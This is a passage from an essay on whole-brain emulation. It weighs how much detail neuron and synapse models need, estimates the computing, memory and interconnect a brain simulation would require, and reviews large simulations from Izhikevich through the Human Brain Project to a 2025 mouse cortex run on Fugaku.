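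At a finer level of detail, molecular dynamics simulates the individual atoms of an ion channel. Typical runs cover billionths of a second or less, and powerful machines reach a few microseconds, but channels often take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect the method to supply numbers for coarser models instead.

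| Model | State variables | Operations per simulated millisecond | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1 | about 5 | bursts, adaptation, channels, shape |
| Izhikevich | 2 | 13, or hundreds to thousands for accurate solutions | channels, shape |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 4 | about 1,200 | shape |
| Five compartments | 20 or more | about 6,000 | fine branches |
| 639 compartments | thousands | about 800,000 | most chemistry inside the cell |
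| Molecular dynamics | position and velocity of every atom | out of reach for a whole neuron | little, but it covers only a few molecules |

### Synapse models

In the simplest synapse model, each spike of the sending neuron makes the receiving neuron's voltage jump by a fixed amount, the synapse's weight. If each synapse contributes 5 millivolts, four simultaneous spikes take the cell in the example above from rest to threshold.

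At a real synapse, the chemical signal opens channels that stay open for a while. Modellers represent this as a conductance that rises and decays:

g(t) = g_max·k·(e^(−t/τ_decay) − e^(−t/τ_rise))

I_syn = g(t)·(E_syn − V)

Here k is a scaling factor that makes the peak equal g_max, and E_syn is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell. The current shrinks as V approaches E_syn, so two excitatory synapses close together usually have less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

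Excitatory synapses in the cortex use two main receptors, AMPA and NMDA. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) simulates AMPA conductance with a decay time of 3 milliseconds and NMDA conductance with one of 70. Magnesium ions also block NMDA channels until the local voltage V rises, which modellers express by multiplying the conductance g(t) by 1/(1 + c·e^(−γV)), where c and γ are constants. An NMDA synapse therefore has much more effect when its neighbours are already active. If enough neighbouring NMDA synapses are active together, they set off a large, lasting rise in voltage in that branch of the dendrite, called an NMDA spike.

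Synapses also weaken or strengthen over milliseconds to seconds of use. The Tsodyks–Markram model, which Henry Markram helped to develop in the 1990s, gives each synapse a stock of transmitter R, between 0 and 1, and a fraction u of it that each spike releases. At a spike, u increases by U(1 − u), the receiving cell gets a response proportional to u·R, and R falls by u·R. Between spikes both recover:

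R' = (1 − R)/τ_rec

u' = −u/τ_fac

If a synapse has U = 0.5, a recovery time of 800 milliseconds, and a u that fades almost at once, the first spike uses half the stock. Twenty milliseconds later the stock has recovered to only 51 per cent, so a second spike has about half the effect of the first. If U is instead 0.1 and u fades very slowly, the second response is about 1.7 times the first. The first synapse emphasizes the start of a signal and the second emphasizes its continuation, but a synapse count would be the same for both. Modelling changes that last for hours or longer requires further rules.

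Because a neuron has thousands of synapses, simulating them often takes more computing resources than simulating the neuron itself. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) compared three published circuit models. Memory bandwidth demand depended more on whether the synapses were modeled as currents or conductances than on whether the neurons had branches.

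### Predicting the spikes of real neurons

The best large-scale evidence for simple models comes from the Allen Institute for Brain Science. Teeter, Iyer and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized leaky integrate-and-fire models classify multiple neuron types*, fitted point-neuron models to recordings from 645 cells in slices of mouse visual cortex. Experimenters injected fluctuating currents that resembled natural input into each cell's soma. The researchers fitted the models to the responses to some currents and tested them on a current they had held back.

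Each model's score was the percentage of the variation in spike times it explained, to within 10 milliseconds. Real cells do not respond identically each time they receive the same input, so 100 per cent meant predicting a cell's response as well as its own earlier responses did. The plain integrate-and-fire model had a median score of 70.2 per cent. The most elaborate version, which had five state variables (the voltage, two currents that follow each spike, and two components of a moving threshold), had a median of 77.6 per cent. Its median was 84 per cent for inhibitory neurons, 75 per cent for excitatory neurons, and nearly 97 per cent for one group of fast-firing inhibitory cells.

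Detailed multi-compartment models of cells in the same database scored no better, with a median of 69.3 per cent when their dendrites had active channels. But modellers had tuned them to match other features of the recordings, such as the shape of the spike, which weakens the evidence against detailed models. Teeter and colleagues found the same problem in their own models, where adding more realistic reset rules alone improved the match to the voltage between spikes but made the spike times less accurate.

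These results show that a few variables can describe how a soma turns current into spikes. The experiments did not test dendrites, where most synapses are, because the current was injected directly into the soma. Teeter and colleagues also left out random failures at synapses and the effects of neuromodulators, and they excluded cells for which any model explained less than 20 per cent of the variance in the training data. The tolerance of 10 milliseconds may also be too generous, as they noted that nobody knew how precisely timed the spikes in a network model need to be.

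### Matching one detailed neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev and colleagues tested what the branches add by stimulating the synapses of a simulated neuron, the 639-segment model of a rat's pyramidal cell. They sent random spikes through one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output from the same input, millisecond by millisecond.

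As a check, the researchers first applied the method to an integrate-and-fire neuron, and a network with a single hidden unit copied it almost perfectly. For the pyramidal cell, only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each gave a good match. ELSC, the researchers' own institute, put the equivalent at about 600 to 900 artificial point neurons in its *In the Spotlight*. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors, one layer of 128 units was enough, so most of the complexity came from the way NMDA synapses reinforce one another.

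Beniaguev and colleagues stressed that their network's size was only an upper limit, since a better design might need fewer units. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) built a unit with several internal memories that fade at different speeds and a small network that combines those memories with new input. It matched the same cell with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with around 10 million for the original network. A version that first summed the inputs on each stretch of branch needed only about 8,000.

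Much of the original network's size therefore came from its lack of internal memory, which meant it had to recompute the cell's state from past input at every step. The smaller unit is still much more complex than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed between 10 and 20 memory variables and had to combine inputs in a strongly nonlinear way. The version with 8,000 parameters also performed worse when its inputs were not grouped by the layout of the branches. A point neuron omits that layout, as does a connectome that records only how many synapses join each pair of cells.

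The standard of success in both papers may also be too lenient. The score is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen one without, and a good match meant about 0.991. If a cell spikes once a second, 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds are empty, so a score of 0.991 means that, on average, about nine empty milliseconds rank above the one with the spike. Some of these are probably close to the spike, which would be a minor error, but the number can't be determined from the score.

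Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023), in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, showed that a model can score well on such measures while missing events that affect when a neuron spikes. They simulated a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, with 2,200 inputs like those it would receive as an animal ran round a circular track. A simple two-layer model explained 96 per cent of the variation in the soma's voltage below threshold. Most of what it missed was small bumps caused by sodium spikes in the dendrites. These bumps had a disproportionate influence on when the cell spiked, yet a score of the kind Beniaguev and colleagues used could not distinguish predictions that included them from those that did not. The simulated cell produced dendritic spikes because Kim and colleagues had placed some related inputs close together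 on the same branches, so how much this matters in a living animal depends on how its synapses are arranged.

All three studies used a simulated cell as their target, so their results depend on our best models of dendrites, which may be wrong. Recordings from human tissue provide more direct evidence. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that some dendrites produce calcium spikes that are strongest for inputs just at threshold and weaker for stronger ones. Such a branch can respond to input X or input Y alone but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or. A neuron that only adds up its inputs and compares the sum with a positive threshold cannot do this, because if X and Y each exceed the threshold alone, their sum must exceed it too. Human cells may also have more capacity for such operations than rodent cells. In simulations from *Biophysical and computational insights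 from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a human cell could sustain about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 for a rat cell.

Researchers have since begun to vary the complexity of neurons within whole networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses Spieler and colleagues' unit to change how much each neuron can compute while keeping the connections fixed. As its title indicates, the value of a given pattern of connections depends on what the individual neurons can do. If that is true of brains, a model with the right wiring but overly simple neurons could lose some of the wiring's benefit.

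### Fitting a model to a cell

A detailed model needs the density of every kind of channel in every part of the cell, and nobody can measure all these densities directly. Modellers used to adjust a few by hand until the simulated voltage resembled a recording. Most now have a computer search for the values. A genetic algorithm starts with many random sets of parameters, simulates the cell with each, and compares features such as the firing rate and the height of the spikes with the recorded ones. It keeps the best sets, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats this for many generations.

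Differentiable simulators such as Jaxley, which Michael Deistler and colleagues introduced in 2024, are more direct. They calculate how a slight change in each parameter would affect the mismatch between model and recording, then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it. Programmers train artificial neural networks the same way. The method needs equations that change smoothly, as Hodgkin–Huxley's usually do, so the sudden reset in an integrate-and-fire model causes difficulties.

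Either method can find a model that fits well and is still wrong. The cell in the integrate-and-fire example had a resistance R of 100 megohms, a capacitance C of 200 picofarads, and a threshold 20 millivolts above rest. A second cell with twice the resistance, half the capacitance, and a threshold 40 millivolts above rest has the same time constant. Injected current changes its voltage twice as much, but the voltage must rise twice as far to reach threshold. If both cells reset to rest after each spike, they spike at the same times for any injected current, so a modeller who has only the injected current and spike times can't tell which cell produced them. But if the modeller then gives both cells synapses that each raise the voltage by 5 millivolts, the first cell needs four simultaneous inputs to spike and the second needs eight.

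Recording the voltage as well would settle this case, but detailed models have many channels with overlapping effects, and an electrode in the soma picks up little of what happens in distant branches. Teeter and colleagues note that repeated fits of a detailed model to the same data can produce widely different parameters, a single-cell version of the degeneracy in the lobster's stomach circuit. *Systematic generation of biophysically detailed models for diverse cortical neuron types*, which also used Allen Institute recordings, found that models with smaller training errors usually predicted responses to new, noisy currents better, with exceptions in both directions.

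### Whether the omitted detail matters to a network

There is a good argument for Bostrom's bet that simple standardized elements could replace neurons. Most communication between cortical neurons depends only on spikes, so whatever happens inside one cell affects the others mainly by changing when that cell spikes. Spikes vary when the same stimulus is repeated, so a brain that relied on their exact timing would be unreliable. A network of many neurons might well average out the remaining errors.

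Markram objected to the crude neurons in Modha's cat-scale simulation, and he has the stronger argument about single cells. Dendrites can perform operations that a point neuron cannot, and in Kim and colleagues' model they affect spike timing. This doesn't show that a network of point neurons would compute something different from a network of detailed neurons, because errors in single cells could cancel out or build up as they spread.

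Which side is right also depends on what the simplified neurons are for. Someone building an intelligent machine can use a few point neurons in place of a dendrite that computes exclusive-or, then train the network until it works. Bostrom planned to train his network, so simplification would have done his project little harm. Someone copying a brain can't make such changes freely, because the copy has to keep the measured wiring and synaptic strengths. Those strengths suit a neuron with branches, so replacing it with a single point neuron may change the computation.

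Defenders of the hardware argument can reply that faster computers will let us keep the branches. This is a good reply for the weak claim, and the extra computation may turn out to be small. Beniaguev and colleagues' network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model it imitated, and *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses similar work that uses artificial networks in place of realistic neurons in large simulations. But the strong claim gains little from this, because each added branch and channel adds quantities that somebody has to measure. If a detailed model has the wrong channel densities, a fast imitation of it will reproduce the resulting errors.

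No study described here has compared models with real neurons receiving input through their dendrites, a test that would settle how much detail a model of a single cell needs. Teeter and colleagues used real neurons but bypassed the dendrites, while Beniaguev and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used the dendrites of simulated neurons. An experimenter could use light to activate many identified synapses on a living neuron in natural patterns while recording its spikes. Modellers would then fit every type of model to the spike timing in part of the data, with equal effort for each, and test them on the rest.

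Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the experiment that would decide how much detail network models need. It compares models of a small piece of tissue, built at several levels of detail, with the living tissue. Every model, from point neurons to neurons with full branches, should keep the measured connections and synaptic strengths. Markram's colleagues at the Blue Brain Project built part of this comparison by reducing the neurons in his simulated cortical circuit to point neurons while keeping its complex synapses, as Cremonesi and Schürmann describe. But comparing two models shows only whether the detail matters in the more detailed model, which may differ from the living tissue.

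If the point-neuron models predicted the living tissue's activity as well as repeated trials of the tissue predict one another, Bostrom would be right about that circuit. If only the branched models did, premise 1 could still hold, but researchers would need many more measurements. If the branched models also failed, even with directly measured channel densities and synaptic strengths, the cause would probably be something the models' electrical equations leave out, such as the chemistry inside the cells.

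## How much computing power, memory and communication a brain simulation needs

Testing premise 4, that computing power is the main thing lacking, means comparing what a brain simulation requires with what existing machines can do. Researchers usually state both in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18. A simulation also needs enough memory to hold the state of every neuron and synapse, and links fast enough to carry spikes between chips.

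### Estimates for the human brain

Bostrom got his upper figure of 10^17 operations per second by multiplying four numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom rounded the result to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation. His firing rate looks much too high. Zanichelli and colleagues give typical baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus, and at two spikes per second Bostrom's formula gives 5 × 10^15. But the formula also leaves out what a neuron does between signals. Bostrom conceded that tracking time to the nearest millisecond would raise the figure tenfold, but he didn't change his estimate because he thought his other numbers were too high.

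Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina instead of counting synapses. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 10^6 × 10, or 10^9, instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions per second. This assumes that the programs do everything the retina does, and that a piece of cortex needs no more computing than a piece of retina of the same size.

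Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several methods, including these two. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina because of the doubts above. He found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10 per cent.

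One of Carlsmith's methods uses physics to set an upper limit on the computing power needed. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each operation a computer would need to match it, the computer needs no more than about 10^22 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but he thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed this limit.

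AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) estimated the brain's computing power from its communication speed instead. Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measure how fast a computer follows links through a large network, and AI Impacts estimated that the brain achieves between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Supercomputers typically achieved about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, so one that communicates as fast as the brain would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This conversion assumes that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as supercomputers, which AI Impacts had not investigated.

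Supercomputers have passed most of these figures. By Carlsmith's account, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. This was four times Bostrom's upper figure, and it came within the period he predicted, but no emulation of a human brain followed. Moravec and Carlsmith were estimating the computing needed to perform the brain's tasks, and emulation may need far more, so its absence is weaker evidence against the hardware argument than it may seem.

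### How the level of detail changes the estimate

For emulation, the estimates in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap range from 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. Nobody is that unsure about the size of the brain. Almost the whole range comes from different assumptions about which quantities a program must update, and how often:

| What the program tracks | Number of quantities | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
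|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Electrical state of each compartment | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Amounts of small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^21 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |

A network of spiking point neurons falls between the top two rows, at about 10^18 FLOP/s. According to AI Impacts, the levels that the 2007 workshop favoured need 10^18, 10^22 (for electrical compartments) and 10^25 FLOP/s (for small molecules). El Capitan, an American supercomputer that Zanichelli and colleagues put at 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is fast enough for the lowest level. Electrical compartments would take nearly 6,000 such machines, and small molecules nearly six million.

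This puts premises 1 and 4 in tension. If simple neuron models are good enough, existing machines already have roughly the computing power a brain simulation needs. Computing power is what's missing today only if a simulation needs much more detail, in which case the existing neuron models are not good enough.

### A mouse brain on existing chips

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each needs between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s and between 15 and 30 kilobytes of memory, depending on whether the modeller uses a point neuron or one with five compartments:

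70 million × 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s = 0.02 to 0.28 petaFLOP/s

70 million × 15 to 30 kilobytes = about 1 to 2 terabytes

Synapses account for most of the memory a simulation needs. Mouse cortex has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre. If the rest of the brain is equally dense, the whole brain, at 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, contains about 220 billion. Storing one 32-bit number for each takes 0.9 terabytes.

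The arithmetic figure is less certain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web version of the same report, gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse, 50 to 100 times the full text's figure of about 0.1 petaFLOP/s. Synapse updates may explain the gap. A program that updates 220 billion synapses 10,000 times a second, with three operations per update, needs 6.6 petaFLOP/s for the synapses alone.

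Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic under either estimate. In 2024 xAI built a cluster called Colossus from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a theoretical peak of about 100 exaFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or 1 petaFLOP/s per chip. A mouse simulation would need less than a third of one chip's arithmetic capacity by the lower estimate, and five to ten chips by the higher one. But an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so the mouse's 1 to 2 terabytes would fill 13 to 25 of them. Nvidia's later Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so four to seven would be enough. Schons estimates in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that a mouse simulation would need about 20 chips in total and a human simulation about 20,000.

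In the web version, the estimate for a human brain is 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 exaFLOP/s. Colossus had about ten times that computing speed and, at 80 gigabytes per chip, 8 petabytes of memory. So in 2024 one company already owned enough peak arithmetic and memory capacity to simulate a human brain at this level of detail, but nobody had the measurements to load into it. These capacity figures also leave out the time spent moving data, so they don't show whether Colossus could have run the simulation in real time.

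### Why moving data takes longer than calculating

A processor can only calculate with numbers it has fetched from memory. Much of the work in artificial intelligence consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which lets a chip use each number it fetches many times. A brain simulation typically uses the strength of a synapse only once per fetch, so the chip's arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

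Suppose a chip holds 288 gigabytes and can read 8 terabytes per second, about the speed of a Blackwell Ultra. Reading the whole memory once takes 36 milliseconds. If the program advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has to read the whole memory at each step, it runs 360 times slower than real time, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

Bostrom could reasonably ignore memory in 1998 because computers then had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, a ratio he argued had hardly changed in the history of computing. A brain with 5 × 10^14 synapses, one byte per synapse and 10^17 operations per second needs only 0.005 bytes for each operation per second, so a computer fast enough to simulate it would have had far more memory than it needed. The ratio has since fallen sharply, to about 0.24 bytes per FLOP/s in Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 and about 0.003 in El Capitan. That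 is below the 0.005 that Bostrom's numbers imply, so a computer with El Capitan's ratio would run out of memory before it ran out of speed.

Cremonesi and Schürmann's comparison of three circuits also explains why the choice of synapse model affects memory bandwidth so much. If a program models synapses as currents, it can add each incoming spike's effect to a running total for the receiving neuron, then update only the neuron until the next spike arrives. For synapses modelled as conductances, the program they analysed must revisit every synapse at every step, because the current through each one depends on the neuron's changing voltage. Even so, Cremonesi and Schürmann concluded that memory bandwidth and the delay in sending messages would become severe bottlenecks for all three circuits as the number of neurons grew.

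That delay matters because chips simulating different parts of a brain have to exchange spikes. Signals take time to travel along nerve fibres, so the chips can work independently for as long as the shortest signal delay in the model, then swap all their spikes at once. If the shortest delay is one millisecond, they must swap spikes 1,000 times per simulated second. To keep up with real time, each exchange and the calculation before it must together take less than a millisecond, and adding chips shortens only the calculation.

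Karlheinz Meier, a co-developer of Europe's Human Brain Project, made a similar point in The Next Platform's *Strong Scaling Key to Redrawing Neuroscience Borders*. Extra processors help a programmer simulate a larger network at the same speed (weak scaling), but running the same network faster (strong scaling) is much harder. A human brain needs 100 petabytes of memory if each detailed cell model takes up a megabyte. Meier thought it was easy to conclude that a machine with that much memory and an exaFLOP/s of arithmetic would be enough, but because of the difficulty of strong scaling, it may not be.

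The number of messages also depends on the wiring. Suppose a simulation spreads a human brain over 20,000 chips. If a neuron's 5,000 targets are scattered among them at random, each spike has to reach about 4,400 chips. If 4,000 of the targets are on the neuron's own chip, each spike has to reach only about 1,000 others. Programmers can place connected neurons together only if they know which ones are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues left interconnect out of their comparison of computing requirements partly because estimating it would require accurate connectomes. Without premise 2, nobody can say exactly how much hardware premise 4 requires.

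### How long a hundredfold speed-up would take

Over roughly the past two decades, peak arithmetic has grown threefold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Engineers call the widening gap between processors and the data they need the memory wall. If a resource grows by a factor r every two years, a hundredfold improvement takes 2 × log(100)/log(r) years:

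| Resource | Growth every two years | Years to grow a hundredfold | Growth after 8.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3× | 8.4 | 100× |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6× | 19.6 | 7× |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 27.4 | 4× |

The largest human-scale simulation would need to run roughly a hundred times faster to reach real time, and Schons attributes most of its slowness to interconnect. If interconnect is the bottleneck and nothing else changes, past trends suggest that closing the gap will take about 27 years, whereas extrapolating from processor speeds would suggest about eight. These trends may not continue, but they show how misleading a forecast based on FLOP/s alone can be.

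An emulation 100 times slower than the brain would still run the brain's algorithm, so the slowdown does not refute the weak claim. But it would make the emulation much less useful. A simulated day would take more than three months. Ten years of childhood would take a thousand years, so Bostrom's plan to raise an artificial network like a child would be hopeless.

Buying more chips would shorten the wait. Each chip has its own memory, so doubling the number of chips halves the data that each has to read. A project with enough money can get around the memory bandwidth limit this way, until communication between the chips takes up most of the time.

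Better software might help with communication. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that AI companies have spent a decade learning how to divide one large calculation among thousands of chips, whereas most computational neuroscientists still work on a single chip or a small cluster. Some of today's slowness therefore probably comes from too little programming effort, and better programs could remove it without new hardware.

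### Event-driven simulation and neuromorphic machines

The largest saving may come from skipping unnecessary updates. A conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse at each step, typically 10,000 times per simulated second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the sending neuron spikes four times per simulated second, the simulation updates the synapse four times in that second instead of 10,000.

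In the earlier example, the chip would then read its 288 gigabytes about four times per simulated second. That is about 1.2 terabytes, well below the 8 terabytes it can read per second. The real gain would be smaller, because spikes arrive at scattered places in memory and chips read scattered data more slowly than sequential data.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven simulation would reduce the computing requirement by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. In densely connected networks with high firing rates, keeping track of so many events cancels much of that reduction. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are also hard to simulate this way, because their voltages and channels change continuously. But synapses usually account for most of the computation, so a program that updates such neurons at every step and their synapses only when spikes arrive still needs much less computing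 power.

Neuromorphic machines build this approach into the hardware. Their chips typically keep memory close to the circuits that use it and send messages only when a model neuron spikes. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

Hala Point has about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, but only about 110 synapses per neuron. Its total number of synapses is little more than half the mouse's estimated 220 billion. Announcements that compare neuromorphic machines with animal brains by neuron count can greatly overstate the machines' relative size, because synapses take up most of the memory.

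Neuromorphic machines can run into the memory wall too. Cremonesi and Schürmann recount that SpiNNaker, another brain-inspired machine, supports only a restricted range of synapse models in real time because each part can fetch only a limited number of synaptic parameters per step. They also cite a 2018 comparison in which ordinary graphics chips, under certain conditions, used less energy than neuromorphic hardware for the same job. Special hardware may well make brain simulations cheaper and faster, but its designers have to choose early which details of a synapse to include, and nobody yet knows which ones matter.

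### What the estimates leave out

Zanichelli and colleagues' calculations cover running a finished model. They include short-term weakening and strengthening of synapses in the more detailed case, but no long-term plasticity, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. Adding long-term plasticity would mean writing new synaptic strengths to memory as well as reading old ones, and probably storing a record of each synapse's recent activity. Storing four numbers instead of one for each of the mouse's 220 billion synapses would take 3.5 terabytes instead of 0.9.

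The calculations also omit neuromodulators and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. How much computing they would add is very uncertain. If a modulator such as dopamine acts mainly through slow changes in concentration across a region, tracking it would take little extra computing. If the simulation must instead track the chemistry inside each compartment of each cell, the requirement rises towards the roadmap's 10^25 FLOP/s, well beyond any existing computer.

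Fitting a model to data could easily take more computation than running it, because researchers may have to repeat the simulation many thousands of times. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure because the amount depends heavily on the model, the data and the method. If fitting a mouse model required a million simulated seconds, or about twelve days, it would take more than three years on a system running 100 times slower than real time.

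Carlsmith gives an example from artificial networks with a far larger gap. Training one image-recognition network took about a billion times as much arithmetic as using it to classify a single image.

Fitting is probably the best case for the strong claim, because a lack of computing power could delay a good model even when researchers have enough for a single run. Faster machines would let them try more parameter settings and use more detailed models. But researchers can't tell which settings are right without enough recordings to compare the simulations with.

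Schons thinks the central challenge of brain emulation is obtaining those data. He estimates that a single 1980s computer chip could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as *C. elegans* has.

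## What the largest brain simulations have shown

If computing power is the main thing lacking, brain simulations should do more of what brains do as they get larger. Size had stopped being the obstacle by 2005, when Eugene Izhikevich, who had published his two-variable neuron model in 2003, simulated 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. One second of brain time took 50 days to simulate, about 4.3 million times slower than real time. Storing the synapses would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the connections at every time step. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, as living brains do. Izhikevich remarked that simulating one second could not contribute much to neuroscience, even with a model as large as a human brain.

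Twenty-one years later, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, reported a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Their engineering is far more sophisticated, but they still used point neurons and chose the individual connections at random, and their evidence that the network resembles a brain is still a picture of its activity.

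| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Source of the connectivity | Slowdown factor | What the modellers checked against biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | point | random, within an anatomical plan | 4.3 million | presence of alpha and gamma rhythms |
| IBM cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 9 trillion | point | statistics from cat visual cortex | about 640 at one spike per second | spread of activity, rhythms |
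| Blue Brain, 2015 | 31,000 | 37 million | multi-compartment | near-contacts between reconstructed cells, thinned by rules | — | experiments in slices and living animals |
| Cerebellum on the K computer, 2020 | 68 billion | about 5 trillion | point | anatomical rules | 578 | activity during an eye-movement reflex |
| Digital Twin Brain, 2022 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | MRI scans | 65 to 119 | brain scans, used for fitting |
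| Macaque visual cortex, Jülich, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | point | fibre tracing and statistical estimates | 15 | spike recordings and scans, in earlier work |
| Random network, Jülich, 2025 | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | point | random | — | none, a performance test |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | multi-compartment | fibre tracing between regions | 32 | no comparison in the announcements |
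| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | MRI scans | — | spike patterns, by eye |

### Markram's dispute with IBM

*The Cat Is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) described a simulation by Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM that had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. Its synapses could change with activity, and a stimulus set off waves that spread from layer to layer. IBM's press release described the simulation as near real-time, although it ran hundreds of times slower than real time. The paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, a supercomputing award.

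Henry Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copying in journalists, in which he called the announcement a hoax and a publicity stunt. He objected that Modha's neurons were mere points, without branches or realistic ion channels, and that the network was not even close to an ant's brain in complexity. Its size didn't impress him either, since Izhikevich had already run a network about 60 times as large. IBM stood by its work.

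Markram was right that a network with as many neurons as a cat's cortex need not work like a cat's cortex. The paper mostly claimed that its simulation matched the cortex's scale, which was true, but the publicity made it sound as if a cat had been simulated. Markram's objection also counts against his own project, because in 2009 nobody had tested detailed and crude networks against the same living tissue.

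### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project delivered

In 2015, Markram's team described a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of a young rat's cortex in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. The researchers classified its 31,000 neurons into 207 types by shape and electrical behaviour. To wire the model, they packed reconstructed cells into a virtual block of tissue, found the places where fibres came close enough to touch, and removed most of these contacts so that the rest agreed with the available measurements.

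The circuit reproduced several experiments that the team had not used to tune it. It also switched from synchronized bursts to irregular activity when the simulated calcium level outside the cells fell. These results are much better evidence for the model than the presence of a rhythm, because a wrong model could easily have failed to produce them. But they are evidence about the general behaviour of a piece of cortex. The rat had not learned anything that researchers could look for in the model, and the model's individual connections were not that rat's.

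Markram had meanwhile persuaded the European Union to fund a far larger effort, the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros over ten years. Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron* presented the goal as a complete simulation of the human brain, and compared it to a very powerful flight simulator. According to TOP500's *The Human Brain Project Will Push the Boundaries of Supercomputing*, the project's computing division was to provide the machines for cellular simulations "up to the size of a full human brain".

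In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the Human Brain Project's narrow aims and its management. After a mediation, the project took control away from Markram and his close colleagues and shifted its focus to shared tools and data. It cost roughly 600 million euros and ended in 2023 without producing a simulation of a human brain.

The Human Brain Project left behind useful but more modest results: brain atlases, a research platform called EBRAINS, and better simulation software. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a later generation of models with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, thousands of times smaller than a human brain. They run on NEST, a program for simulating networks of spiking neurons. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre, one of NEST's leading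 developers, credits the project with much of the program's progress.

Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024. One of its later models covered 4.2 million neurons of a rat's somatosensory cortex, the part that handles touch. That is over a hundred times the size of the 2015 circuit, but about one neuron for every 20,000 in the human brain, which Markram had promised to simulate by 2019.

These projects aren't a clean test of premise 4, because quarrels over management and money also slowed them. But the supercomputers Markram was waiting for have since arrived, and other groups have used them.

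### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025, a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. It has roughly the same kind of detail as Blue Brain's 2015 circuit and about 300 times as many neurons.

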